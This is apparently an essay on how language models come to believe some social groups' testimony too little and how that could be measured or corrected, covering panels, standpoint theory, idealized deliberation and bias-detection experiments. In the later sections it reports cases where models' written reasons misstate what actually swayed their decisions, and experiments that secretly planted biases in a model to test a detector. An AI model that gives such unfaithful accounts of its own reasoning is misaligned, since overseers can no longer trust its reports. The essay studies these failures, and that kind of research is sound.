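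The developer could then choose individuals by lot. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) describes how to train models on ratings from a representative panel chosen this way. But a group that makes up a tenth of the population would get about a tenth of the seats, and the majority could still outvote it. To correct a prejudice against that group, the developer might have to give it more seats on questions that concern it.

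She must also decide how far to believe the panel. If B raters report that B speakers are right 80% of the time, and she discounts the raters as she discounts other B speakers, her trust in B speakers will change little. Carmona thinks people owe one another a minimum of trust unless they have evidence against it. Under that rule, anyone who rejects the panel's verdict has to give a reason, but the rule doesn't settle the matter once both sides have produced evidence.

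### Absorbed prejudice

People can learn a prejudice against their own group. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins argues that stereotypes such as the "Mammy", a Black servant devoted to a white family, influence everyone's thinking, including African American women's. Carmona cites the philosopher José Medina's similar point that someone who feels inferior may believe outsiders too much and people like herself too little. If B raters had absorbed half of the model's 20-point discount, they would put B speakers at 70%, and a model that learned to match them would keep half of its error.

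Standpoint theorists can reply that they claim an advantage only for people who have examined their situation together. Schlüter stresses the need for *counter-publics*, where members of a disadvantaged group can talk without being overheard by those with power over them. He thinks these settings have helped people develop concepts like "sexual harassment", and he therefore objects to Anderson's call for integration in every area of life. He wants privileged groups to remove the barriers that keep others out, but he thinks disadvantaged groups should remain free to meet separately. Anderson also allows for such meetings, though Schlüter thinks she values them mainly as a refuge from the stress of integration.

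Suvarna and colleagues recruited individual raters through Prolific, an online service, as did Ali and colleagues. In standpoint theory's terms, these raters supplied perspectives rather than a standpoint. A developer could instead let members of a group discuss the examples together before rating them, or consult organisations the group has built. This might reduce absorbed prejudice, but it would be harder to choose whom to consult, because organisations have their own leaders and interests.

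### Disagreement within a group

Members of a group may still disagree after they have talked. Ali and colleagues found that agreement about toxicity was 0.44 among Black raters, 0.38 among women and 0.33 among conservatives, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) criticises comparisons between members and outsiders because they treat all people of colour as if they experienced hateful language in the same way. It predicts low agreement within communities about texts that contain slurs.

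Feminists had a similar argument about standpoint theory. Critics said it presented the experience of white, middle-class academics as every woman's. Collins and bell hooks responded by developing standpoints based on Black women's experience. If a developer kept dividing groups this way, each group would eventually have too few raters to learn much from.

Groups can differ from each other even when their own members disagree, and a model doesn't always have to pick one answer. It could report that 70% of a group's members find a remark degrading and 30% don't. But a moderator who must remove the remark or leave it up needs a rule for turning those figures into a decision, and the members may disagree about the rule too.

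## The view that idealized deliberation sets the standard

People who disagree might come to agree if they had more time, knew more and listened to one another properly. On the idealized deliberation view, a speaker should get the credibility people would give her after such a discussion. A model is prejudiced to the extent that it gives her more or less than that.

This standard is attractive because it can exist even if everyone alive is prejudiced. Nobody in Solomon's village could judge women's reasoning neutrally, but the villagers would presumably change their minds if they got to know the women he later studied with, which is a reason to call their present view mistaken. The standard also covers questions that no record can settle, such as whether a remark was degrading, because people could discuss them and perhaps agree.

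The best-known versions of the idea concern moral norms or what people should want, so they need some adapting before they apply to credibility.

### Habermas's conditions for argument

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argues that anyone who tries to convince others, instead of threatening or tricking them, has to assume that reasons will decide the matter. In *Communicative Ethics*, Habermas (1998) lists four features of an argument of this kind. It excludes nobody who could make a relevant contribution, everyone has an equal opportunity to contribute, the participants mean what they say, and no coercion affects their answers, so only the better reasons count. He had earlier called a discussion that met such conditions an ideal speech situation. In his account, a norm is valid only if everyone concerned could accept it as a participant in such a discussion.

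An equal opportunity to speak doesn't guarantee that anyone will believe the speaker. Tom Robinson testified at his own trial, and the jury convicted him anyway. Habermas's last condition rules this out, since a juror who discounts a witness's word because of the witness's race isn't responding only to reasons, even though he thinks he is. To check whether a real discussion met the condition, an observer would already have to know how much weight each speaker's word deserved.

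Habermas also holds that agreement helps to make a moral norm valid, whereas agreement on a factual claim, even after excellent argument, only indicates that the claim is true. So agreeing that B speakers are right 80% of the time could not make it true. Discussion might, however, settle what counts as fair credit, for instance whether a model should believe B speakers less on a subject that schools have kept them from learning.

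Critics object that Habermas builds morality into his conditions and then claims to find it there. He replies that an equal right to speak is a rule of arguing, which creates no moral duties outside the argument. But he also wants to derive from such rules the moral principle that a norm is valid if everyone could freely accept how its general observance would affect each person's interests and values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, none of his critics and perhaps one of his followers think the derivation works, and he kept adding stronger premises to it. The philosopher Seyla Benhabib proposed adding moral premises openly, including universal respect. That would be awkward here, because respect for speakers is close to what the discussion was supposed to produce.

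Habermas would probably object to a model working out the result of a deliberation by itself. He criticises Kant for assuming that each person can test a norm alone by imagining himself in everyone else's situation. He thinks members of a society have to test norms together when they understand themselves in very different ways. A model that predicts a discussion between A and B speakers is likewise testing a norm alone.

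### Full information and extrapolated volition

On full-information accounts, what is good for a person is what she would want, or would want for herself, if she knew all the relevant facts and reasoned well. Richard Brandt (1979) and Peter Railton (1986) proposed influential versions. Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) illustrates the appeal with Betty, who feels passionately about a cause only because she wants to impress a friend and fit in. She would reject the feeling if she knew where it came from. A hearer might similarly stop distrusting B speakers if he realised that he had picked up the distrust to fit in with his friends.

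The standard becomes too easy if the hearer knows everything, because he would then know whether the claim was true and wouldn't need to believe anybody. So he has to know how reliable each speaker is without knowing whether she is right this time. He would then believe that a typical B speaker is right 80% of the time. That figure is correct, but the account gives no way of finding it.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied a similar idea to humanity as a whole. He didn't trust programmers to write down the right moral rules for a superintelligent AI, so he proposed that the AI aim for what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". He included the last condition because people change through contact with others. The AI has to predict how people would influence one another,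 including the social forces that make them kinder, rather than who each person would become if she made all her decisions alone.

This view suits the case of a learned prejudice, because the prejudice might well fade if A and B speakers spent more time together. Yudkowsky mentions how recently black Americans had to ride in the back of the bus, and asks which of today's ordinary practices will horrify people later.

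The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes fit together, or *cohere*. The strength and clarity of a preference count as well as the number of people who hold it, so a weak and confused preference among 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one among 10%. But Yudkowsky admits that if only 20% of people turned out to be kind, the other 80% might vote to disenfranchise them. He calls this a real possibility but still won't write in a list of rights to prevent it, because the programmers would then be deciding for humanity. His remedies are an off switch and perhaps a "Last Judge" who looks at the result before the AI acts on it, so group B's protection depends on who controls the off switch.

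### Predicting who persuades whom

Nobody can hold the ideal discussion, so a model that uses it as a standard has to predict who would persuade whom. If the model expects A members to find B members unconvincing, it will predict that a B member's testimony would change few minds. The model learned that expectation from the same prejudiced text that led it to discount B members, so its prediction relies on the credibility weights that the deliberation was meant to correct.

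The statistician Morris DeGroot's 1974 model of group opinion shows the difficulty precisely. Each member of a group starts with a probability that some claim is true. In every round, each member replaces their probability with a weighted average of everyone's probabilities from the round before, including their own. Each member's weights represent how much they trust each person, add up to 1, and stay the same in every round.

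In a group of three, two A members start at 0 and one B member starts at 1. If everyone weighs all three equally, they agree on (0 + 0 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.33 after one round. In a second case, each A member gives a weight of 0.45 to each A member, including themselves, and 0.10 to the B member, while the B member still weighs all three equally.

| After round | Each A member | B member |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 |
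| 1 | 0.100 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.123 | 0.178 |
| 3 | 0.129 | 0.141 |
| 4 | 0.130 | 0.133 |
| Eventually | 0.130 | 0.130 |

The final figure is an average of the starting opinions, weighted by each member's long-run influence. Let *a* be the influence of each A member and *b* that of the B member. A member's influence equals the trust she receives from each person, multiplied by that person's own influence and added up:

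b = 0.10a + 0.10a + b/3, with 2a + b = 1.

The solution is *a* ≈ 0.435 and *b* ≈ 0.130. Only the B member started at 1, so the group settles at 0.13. More rounds of discussion don't change this result because they don't alter the weights.

The B member ends up agreeing too, partly because she listened to the others more fairly than they listened to her. Someone who saw only the result would find three people who had talked until they agreed. But the result depends on who gives way, which may have nothing to do with who is right. If she had given her own view a weight of 0.90 and each A member's 0.05, the group would have settled at 0.50.

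Real people exchange reasons as well as numbers, and they sometimes change their minds about whom to trust. A language model could predict a much richer discussion than the one in DeGroot's model, but it would still have to predict how convincing each participant would find the others.

### Simulated groups

Developers have a practical reason to try such predictions. *Habermolt* (2026), which explores letting AI representatives deliberate for people, notes that even with an AI mediator, people have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

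In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested whether six recent models could simulate public deliberation in South Korea. In one experiment, groups of six simulated citizens debated policy questions for three rounds, and between 35% and 50% of the participants changed sides. The researchers then ran the same participants again without letting them see each other's responses. In five of the six models, the groups ended with nearly the same balance of opinion as in the debates, which suggests that much of the apparent persuasion did not come from other participants.

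Jang and colleagues also compared the models with a real event. In 2017, a panel of South Korean citizens met for three days to discuss whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among those who took a side, support for resuming was 59.3% before the session and 59.2% after it. The researchers built 498 simulated participants from the records of real survey respondents and put them through a shorter version of the process. With all six models, a majority ended up in favour of halting construction. The real session also included experts and moderators, so the comparison isn't exact, but the simulated participants' opinions already differed from the panel's before the discussion began. Their initial support for resuming ranged from 29% to 89% across the models, against the panel's 57%.

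Another of their tests comes close to measuring the weights in DeGroot's model. Each simulated participant read an argument against its current position. The argument either had no label or was labeled as coming from another participant, an expert or the reader's own previous turn. In every model, fewer participants changed sides when the argument was labeled as another participant's than when it had no label. When it was labeled as their own, 81 to 93% changed sides. The labels didn't mention social groups, so this isn't evidence of prejudice against any particular group. But a developer who relied on these simulations would be giving other people's arguments much less weight, without having chosen to and without being able to justify it.

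Other simulated groups reach agreement too readily. In *The Social Laboratory* (2025), participants run on a small model drifted towards consensus without being told to, and their final positions were more alike after seven rounds than after three. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research finding that simulated participants tended to side with the larger group or with more intelligent members. Either tendency would make a small group of B speakers look as if they had lost the argument.

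A model that predicted people perfectly would also reproduce their prejudices. Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *To Mask or to Mirror*, had 748 people discuss a survival exercise in groups of four and then elect a leader to complete a task for the group. Men did no better at the task than other participants. But when people could see one another's names and genders, they elected men in 65% of groups, and the leader scored 14.5% below the group's best member on average. When animal aliases hid their identities, the share of groups that elected men fell to 55%, and groups chose their best candidate more often.

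The researchers then gave small models from early 2025 the participants' profiles and discussions and had them vote in the participants' place. When the profiles were visible, Gemini 2.5 Flash elected the same leader as the human group 46% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and its leaders fell short of the best member by a similar margin. Claude Haiku 3.5 seldom matched the human choice, but its leaders fell short by only 2%. Claude's task was easier, though, because the best scorers included both a man and someone who wasn't a man in 93% of its groups, compared with 36% of human groups, so there were more ties and fewer ways to choose badly. When participants had aliases, Claude elected men 73% of the time.

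Gemini was better at predicting what people would decide, but Claude's choices were closer to the ideal. Qian and colleagues could judge closeness to the ideal only because they had everyone's task scores. Without those scores, they could not have told whether a departure from what people would have decided was a correction or a mistake.

### Stipulating an equal hearing

A developer could fix the weights instead of predicting them. If everyone gets an equal hearing in the ideal discussion, she can set each weight to one third, and the group in the example settles at 0.33.

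Equal weights are fair only if the three members are equally well placed to know. The B member might be the only one who saw what happened. If everyone gave her a weight of 0.80 and each A member 0.10, the group would settle at 0.80. To choose between 0.33 and 0.80, the developer has to know how much each person deserves to be believed, which the deliberation was supposed to determine. Equal weights also make the result depend on how many people take part. With four A members at 0 instead of two, it would fall to 0.20, even if the two added members knew nothing about the matter.

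She could instead require only Habermas's equal opportunity to contribute. But an equal opportunity to contribute doesn't determine how much each contribution will count, as experiments with real groups show. In *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups of senior and junior members made business decisions. Some groups had no AI. In others, an AI posted its own counterarguments. In the rest, the AI also reworded views that juniors had sent privately and posted them without saying whose they were. Across all the groups, 80% of final decisions matched what the senior members wanted, and neither kind of help was enough to change this.

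*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports that juniors wrote more when the AI relayed their views but felt less safe and less influential. Seniors often discounted the relayed messages because an AI had written them, so hiding the juniors' identity replaced one reason for ignoring them with another. The results don't show which decisions were better, so the seniors may sometimes have been right to discount the messages, but the juniors' greater opportunity to contribute gained them little influence.

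The Habermas Machine comes closer to an equal hearing because it gives participants equal votes. Tessler and colleagues report that groups were less divided after using it, and that statements revised in response to criticism won more approval, even after allowing for the extra time and effort participants had spent on them. Less division is welcome when people have to live with a decision together, but it doesn't show that they weighed one another's testimony fairly, since the group in DeGroot's model that settled at 0.13 also ended in full agreement.

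### Letting participants learn about one another

The weights could also change during the discussion. An A member who questions the B member might discover that she knows the subject well and start to trust her more. This sometimes happens among real people, and Yudkowsky's condition that people had "grown up farther together" seems to depend on this kind of learning.

In a predicted discussion, however, the model supplies the B member's answers. Suppose B speakers are right about 80% of the time, but the model estimates 60% and predicts their answers on that basis. Its imaginary B member will then get about 60 out of 100 questions right, and an A member who began with no prejudice and kept a careful count would conclude that the B member is right 60% of the time. A longer discussion wouldn't correct this, because the prediction can't contain evidence that the model doesn't have.

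Simulated deliberation might still help the model use what it already knows. A model sometimes knows that a source is reliable but fails to act on it, and an imaginary participant could raise the point. In a study by Jang and colleagues, simulated participants nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave over the course of a debate, and most gave reasons for both sides. The researchers suggest using simulated deliberation to give people arguments to consider, though they had no way to test whether those arguments reflect what real groups think.

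To get the missing evidence, the developer would have to bring real B speakers into a discussion or check what they say. The correction would then come from the speakers or the checks, and the ideal would only describe what to aim for.

### Requiring several idealizations to agree

If no single idealization is trustworthy, a developer could run several and accept only what they agree on. Yudkowsky allows a limited search of this kind. If people's extrapolated wishes don't cohere, the AI may extrapolate further or reorder the steps, but if that fails too, it should give up rather than force an answer. He keeps the search small so that programmers can't keep trying versions until they find one they like.

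Suppose the developer uses DeGroot's model but is unsure how much trust A members would give the B member after reflection. She tries 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, and splits the rest of each A member's trust equally between the two A members. The group settles at 0.07, 0.13 and 0.23, respectively. All three results imply that the claim is probably false, and all are below the 0.33 that equal weights would give, because each version assumes a discount. Agreement among the versions would be more informative if some left out the discount, but she would need to know that the discount was unfair to choose those versions.

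Carlsmith's objections concern the choice of idealization more generally, though he says that an ideal-self view of value has been something like his best guess. He first considers an ideal self with full information. Such a being might need a brain the size of a galaxy, and its values could be incomprehensible to the person it came from. He doubts that this person would have to defer to it, any more than a dog's owner should consult a godlike version of the dog.

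The order in which someone learns things may also matter, and full information doesn't determine which order is ideal. Carlsmith imagines that a person's values could depend on which of two novels she reads first, or which of two friends she meets first, even if she eventually has all the same experiences. Similarly, a hearer may come to distrust an institution's officials if she hears B speakers' accounts of it first, or to distrust B speakers if she hears the officials first.

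People's present views about good reasoning may conflict, and using them to settle the procedure would place them beyond criticism. Some people would choose a procedure that protected their beliefs from new evidence. Defining the procedure as the one people would choose after idealization is circular. Carlsmith adds that a procedure can too easily win the approval of the people it produces. Someone who brainwashed him into caring only about paperclips could also make him regard the brainwashing as enlightenment. Similarly, A members who had settled at 0.13 would probably think their discussion had gone well, since it led to what they now believe.

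Yudkowsky had noticed this circle, and argues that a person can't let her wiser self define wisdom before working out who that wiser self would be. She has to use her present judgment to become slightly wiser, and then ask that slightly wiser self what wisdom is. He also dislikes giving wise and kind people extra votes at the start, because somebody would first have to say who they are. His approach avoids the circle but makes the result depend on the starting point. An A member who trusts the B member at 0.10 might agree to listen to her for another hour and still see no reason to trust her more.

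These objections are weaker when the question is factual, because Carlsmith is writing about values and assumes there is no independent truth about them. If B speakers are right 80% of the time, a deliberation that concludes they are right 60% of the time is wrong, no matter who approves of it. But when the question is whether a remark was degrading, and two reasonable procedures give different answers, there may be nothing else to check them against.

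Carlsmith thinks people can tolerate some of this vagueness. A person's possible ideal selves might disagree about a great deal, but hardly any of them would devote their lives to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake. Nearly all of them would likewise reject a rule that a B speaker's word counts for nothing, but they could easily differ on whether her word deserves 60% or 80%. Carlsmith treats ideal selves as advisers and says that each person has to choose which of them to listen to. A developer who adopts one predicted deliberation as the standard makes that choice for everyone the model will judge, including the B speakers, whose side of the discussion the model made up.

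## Whether a prejudiced judge can find its own prejudice

Someone has to notice a prejudice before anyone can correct it. On the reflection view, the judge can notice its own prejudice, though Sherman objects that its own verdicts will always look right to it. The other three views bring in something besides the judge's own beliefs. How much a judge needs that help depends on how well it can find its prejudice alone, which differs between people and models, and between one verdict and many.

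### One verdict and many

Some philosophers argue that nobody can verify any case of ordinary testimonial injustice, in which the hearer doesn't know she is prejudiced. An observer would have to establish that the hearer has a prejudice, that it caused her to doubt the speaker, and that she gave him less credibility than he deserved. They think nobody can know any of these things with any confidence.

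The prejudice is hard to establish because Fricker defines it as a lasting trait, and psychologists have no good way to measure one in someone who sincerely denies having it. Their best-known tool is the Implicit Association Test, which times people as they sort words or pictures into categories. Someone is said to show an implicit bias if they sort faster when "white" shares a key with "pleasant" than when "black" does. But a person's score on a race or gender test can change a lot from one week to the next.

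Even a prejudiced hearer may doubt a speaker for some other reason. Fricker describes a hearer who distrusts a sincere but very shy speaker because she seems shifty. Fricker calls this an innocent mistake because he is following a rule that Fricker supposes is usually reliable. The sceptics ask what happens if he is a white man and the speaker is an African American woman. Prejudice might have made him apply the rule more harshly, but neither he nor anyone watching could tell whether it did on that occasion.

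The deficit is the hardest of the three to detect, because the judge needs a correct amount of credibility to compare with. The sceptics say the evidence in one conversation rarely determines that amount. Two unprejudiced hearers can differ because one is more cautious, and an extremely cautious one might believe a speaker less than a prejudiced hearer would. If an investor's Black stockbroker recommends buying $1,000 of shares and the investor buys only $600, prejudice or ordinary caution might explain the difference.

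A pattern of prejudice is easier to establish than prejudice in a single judgment. Researchers can give one person many equivalent CVs, some with men's names and some with women's, and see whether she rates the women lower. If she does, she tends to treat them unequally, even though nobody can say which of her ratings were affected. The sceptics think this is enough to justify preventive measures. For example, hospitals can act on evidence that staff disregard women's pain without proving that any particular doctor is prejudiced. This also partly answers the complaint that the sceptics put an impossible burden of proof on the victim.

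The argument about the deficit goes too far, at least for factual questions. If a speaker is right 80% of the time on some subject and a hearer assumes she is right only 60% of the time, there is a deficit by the reliability standard, even if no one could detect it in one conversation. But the sceptics are right that unequal ratings aren't enough to identify it, since someone who rates women's CVs lower than men's may be underrating women or overrating men.

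### What people can find out about themselves

To check a verdict by reflection, a hearer would have to work out what she would have thought if she hadn't known who was speaking. People do this badly. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) summarises research on hindsight bias, in which people who know a fact misjudge what they would have thought without it, even when they are told to resist the effect or paid to pretend they don't know. A hearer with the bias blind spot, which Sherman cites, also has little reason to try, because she thinks herself more objective than other people.

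She could instead take an implicit test and train herself until her score improved. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies of ways to change such scores, with 87,418 participants. Several kinds of procedure changed people's scores, typically by less than 0.3 of a standard deviation, but their effects on behaviour were mostly trivial. The exception was a handful of procedures that made people feel threatened, which had a small to moderate effect on behaviour (0.39) and hardly any on scores. In the 63 studies with enough data to test the link, the researchers found no evidence that changing people's scores changed their behaviour.

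One explanation they consider is that these associations are left by whatever a society often pairs together and have little influence of their own, but they don't claim to have shown this. More than four-fifths of the samples consisted entirely of university students, only 3% had training in more than one session, and fewer than 7% followed people over time. Longer training might work better, and poor measures of behaviour might have hidden some real effects.

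Still, a hearer who improves her score on an implicit association test can't conclude that she now treats speakers fairly. The editorial *Twenty Years After Implicit Association Test* concludes that such tests predict behaviour weakly and add almost nothing to what people say about themselves when asked directly. This is another reason to be cautious about the exercises Madva cites, in which stereotypes came to mind less easily after practice.

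### What a swap test finds

A developer can repeat a conversation with a model and change the speaker, and the model won't remember the first version as a person would. Christian and Mazor point out that this makes bias measurable in a single case, which is impossible with people. In the example of groups A and B, the model's answer rises from 0.60 to 0.80 when a developer changes only the speaker's label, so the label must be the cause. The sceptics thought this causal fact was impossible to establish, but the developer established it without knowing whether the statement was true or whether the model has anything like a lasting trait.

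A test for this prejudice has to keep the statement the same and change only the name attached to it. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether models overrate their own writing, explains the problem with comparing different texts. If a judge gives its own answers higher average scores, it may be biased, or the other models' answers may be worse. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, avoided this problem by changing only the names on the texts. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judged blog posts with the true author's name, a false one or none. False names moved the share of votes by up to 50 percentage points and quality ratings by up to 12.

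What the test leaves out is easiest to see in symbols. Let r be a group's true reliability, c the credit the model gives it, and e the model's error, so that c = r + e. The test measures

c_A − c_B = (r_A − r_B) + (e_A − e_B).

If the groups are equally reliable, the first bracket is zero and the gap is the difference between the two errors. Any error the model makes equally about both groups cancels out. If the groups may differ in reliability, the gap alone doesn't determine even that difference.

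The table shows four models judging speakers who are right 80% of the time in both groups. The last column gives the average Brier penalty, where lower is better.

| Credit for A | Credit for B | Gap in the swap test | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.18 |

The first three models pass, including the one that ignores what anybody says. The fourth fails, even though it is more accurate on average than two of the models that pass. If speakers in both groups were really right 60% of the time, the model in the second row would be the correct one.

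### Asking a model to forget who is speaking

A model could in principle run the test on itself, by asking what it would have said about a different speaker. Christian and Mazor tried this with GPT-4.1 and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. They wrote 65 cases calling for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender. They also wrote a blind version of each case that mentioned neither. The table gives the average distance, in log-odds, between a model's answer and its answer to the blind version. A distance of 1.34 means the odds of a "yes" changed by a factor of about four.

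| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a blind version, with the original still in view | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. Most also reduced the average differences between groups, so an audit of those averages alone would have shown progress. In one scholarship case, GPT-4.1 favoured men, but when it was asked to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's gender, it favoured women.

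The researchers also gave each model the answer of a fresh copy of itself that had received only the blind version. Both models usually accepted the copy's answer. Their own answers moved closer to the blind ones than under any instruction alone, and no significant bias for or against a group remained. When the models had to decide for themselves whether to ask for the copy's opinion, they asked in at most 35% of cases, and they sometimes left a "he" or "she" in the question.

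A model that can't imagine not knowing something can still consult a copy of itself that doesn't know it. As with any blind judgment of testimony, a speaker's dialect can still reveal her group, and the copy will find a complaint about a respected employer implausible if the model does. The model can also overrule the copy. In disputes between the user and somebody else, GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict 83% of the time when the verdict favoured the user and 76% of the time when it didn't.

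### Prejudices that nobody has listed

People choosing what to swap tend to think of the prejudices they already know about. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had a model choose instead. The model reads about 30 applications for a job, a loan or a university place and proposes features that might sway a decision. For each feature, a model writes two versions of many applications, one with more of the feature and one with less. The system then counts how often the decision flips in each direction. It reports a hidden bias if flips in one direction clearly outnumber flips in the other and the judge seldom gives the feature as a reason.

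A study of seven models found biases that earlier researchers had identified by hand, mostly in favour of women and minority applicants, and some that those researchers hadn't looked for. Three models approved more loans when the applicant seemed proficient in English, and two approved more when the application was formally written. The increases were 2 to 5 percentage points. These biases are the most relevant to credibility, because a model that prefers polished English in a loan application may well prefer it in a complaint.

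The judge's written reasoning was a poor guide to what had influenced its decisions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, but it gave religion as a reason in only 12% of the responses where the decision flipped. Instead, it described the same debts as too heavy in one version and manageable in the other. A judge that reread its own reasons to look for prejudice would find a sensible remark about debt and could miss the effect of religion.

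Arcuschin and colleagues also tested the search by secretly instructing a model to favour or disfavour applicants with certain features, and the search caught 34 of 40 such cases. But the search can find only the biases that the proposing model suggests, and a model may not suggest a prejudice that it treats as common sense. The search also does not distinguish a prejudice from a fair criterion that the judge left unmentioned, so a person has to do that.

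*BiasScope* (2026) describes a similar search for biases in models that grade answers. Such a search can become repetitive. The paper's list includes an "accuracy bias", an "elaboration bias", an "information bias" and an "educational bias", all of which involve favoring detail too much.

### Judges that criticise their own verdicts

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a model can correct itself. The researchers had three models, Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B, choose the best of several answers to a question. They then showed the model its choice and a description of one bias, and asked whether that bias had affected the choice. The model read its own criticism and chose again. The researchers tested seven biases, such as preferring the longer answer or the one listed first, with 500 examples of each. Self-criticism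 improved the result in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and bias. The exception was gpt-oss-120b's preference for the first answer.

One of the seven biases concerns whom to believe. The researchers took questions with known answers and had another model add references to invented studies and institutions to the wrong answer but not to the right one. The table shows how often each judge still chose the right answer.

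| Judge | No help | Self-criticism | Warning beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.788 | 0.844 | 0.906 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.712 | 0.824 | 0.828 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.510 | 0.656 | 0.748 |

Without help, Gemma did no better than a coin toss. Self-criticism helped all three models, but warning them about false authority before they chose helped more. Of the 106 questions Claude first got wrong, self-criticism corrected 28 and the warning corrected 62.

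Claude's criticisms show why. It often recognised that the citation was invented and the claim false, but still declared the choice unbiased. For example, when asked what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism had confirmed, Claude chose an answer saying that the paper had documented a link with vaccination. As critic, it noted that the journal had retracted the paper and that Wakefield had committed fraud. But it decided that the judge had probably picked the answer because it was relevant, not because it sounded authoritative, so the wrong choice stood.

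This is another instance of the sceptics' second fact. The critic had enough information to see that the answer was wrong, but it was asked what had caused the choice, and a single choice can nearly always be explained without bias. The instructions made this worse by telling the critic to report a bias only on clear evidence and to treat doubtful cases as unbiased. A warning avoids the problem because the judge can give a citation less weight without first concluding that it is biased. Pride doesn't seem to be the cause, since Claude did about equally well when told that another model had made the choice.

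The warning may also have worked less well than its score suggests. The invented citations always accompanied the wrong answer, so a judge that rejected every answer with a citation would have scored 1.0. The experiment can't distinguish a judge that weighs authority properly from one that now trusts it too little. A fairer test would include some right answers with real citations.

All the results in the table also depend on somebody naming the bias. When Yin and colleagues asked Claude only whether "any systematic bias" had affected its choice, it scored 0.808 on false authority, up from 0.788. When they described all seven biases without saying which applied, it scored 0.844, the same as when they named the right one. They call the general question nearly as effective overall, but averaged over the seven biases it raised Claude's score by only 1.8 points, compared with 2.1 for the full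 list and 3.1 for naming the right bias. The general question also made no difference to Claude's tendency to follow a majority. A prejudice that nobody has named would therefore probably be harder for Claude to find.

Yin and colleagues also tried a smaller critic model that other researchers had trained to detect four of the seven biases. It did worse on the three it wasn't trained on, where its advice made the judges less accurate in five of nine cases.

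### Where the right answers came from

Smaller models have much more trouble correcting themselves. In *Self-Debias*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to begin their reasoning with a stereotype, for example that chief executives need to be dominant and so the male candidate fits better. The models interrupted themselves with "Wait" or "But" in 12 to 33% of cases, and even then they usually reached the stereotyped conclusion. Asking four such models to reconsider their answers lowered their average scores on eight tests by 6.5 to 13.5 points.

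Feng and colleagues then trained one of them, Qwen3-8B, and its average score rose from 77.5 to 81.7. Asking the model to reconsider had lowered its score by 13.5 points before training, but now raised it by 0.4. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the training, which required correct answers. The researchers took 10,000 questions from BBQ, a benchmark about stereotypes, and had GPT-4o write explanations.

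A typical BBQ question describes two people, Daniel and Susan, who get difficult maths questions in a job interview, and asks which of them is good at maths. With no further information, the right answer is "Can't answer". In another version, Daniel gets everything wrong and Susan gets the job, so the right answer is Susan. BBQ can provide a neutral standard because its stories are made up.

In later rounds the model trained on 5,000 questions without labels. It revised each answer several times, and the researchers treated the final version as correct if the answer had stopped changing. This worked on a model that had already learned from labelled questions. The same method could easily reward a prejudice in a model that hadn't, because a firmly held prejudice also produces a stable answer. The model that credits B speakers at 60% might still give 60% after every revision.

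Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *I CAN DEBIAS*, searched three models of similar size for the parts that help them avoid stereotypes. They compared the models' internal activity when they gave stereotyped and unstereotyped answers to BBQ questions, and picked out the units that best distinguished the two. These units contained less than 2% of the models' parameters. Switching them off reduced the share of unstereotyped answers from between 67 and 76% to below 5%. Training only these units instead raised the share to 97% or more and made the models more resistant to prompts designed to elicit stereotypes.

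So these models do contain something that counteracts stereotypes, which is encouraging for the reflection view, but it is less clear what that something is. Switching the units off also cut scores on other tasks by about a third on average, and the right answer to every question in the main test was "Can't answer". When the researchers trained models without the versions of the questions that supply enough information, the models learned to refuse indiscriminately. Part of what they found may therefore be a readiness to withhold judgment. That is useful when someone asks who is better at maths, but it doesn't help a B speaker who has reported a broken boiler.

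Zhang and colleagues also used BBQ's answers to decide which responses counted as stereotyped. Yin and colleagues took most of their right answers from existing tests of facts, mathematics and science. In all three projects, someone outside the model knew what it should have said, and used this to train it or to check whether its revised answers were better than its first ones. The researchers needed no right answers to test for a preference for the first-listed answer. They only checked whether the judge made the same choice after they reversed the order, so this method has the same limits as any swap test.

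None of these experiments tested whether a model that believes one social group's reports too little can discover this without being told what to look for. Researchers could test this by inventing two groups, deciding how reliable each one is, training a model on text that routinely doubts one of them, and asking it to review its own verdicts. They would know each group's true reliability and could keep it from the model. The closest experiment is Arcuschin and colleagues', which planted biases in a model, but it did so through instructions and used a separate system to search for them. A prejudice absorbed from thousands of documents might be much harder to find, especially if the model had also absorbed the reasons people give for it.

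## What agreement shows when everyone shares the prejudice

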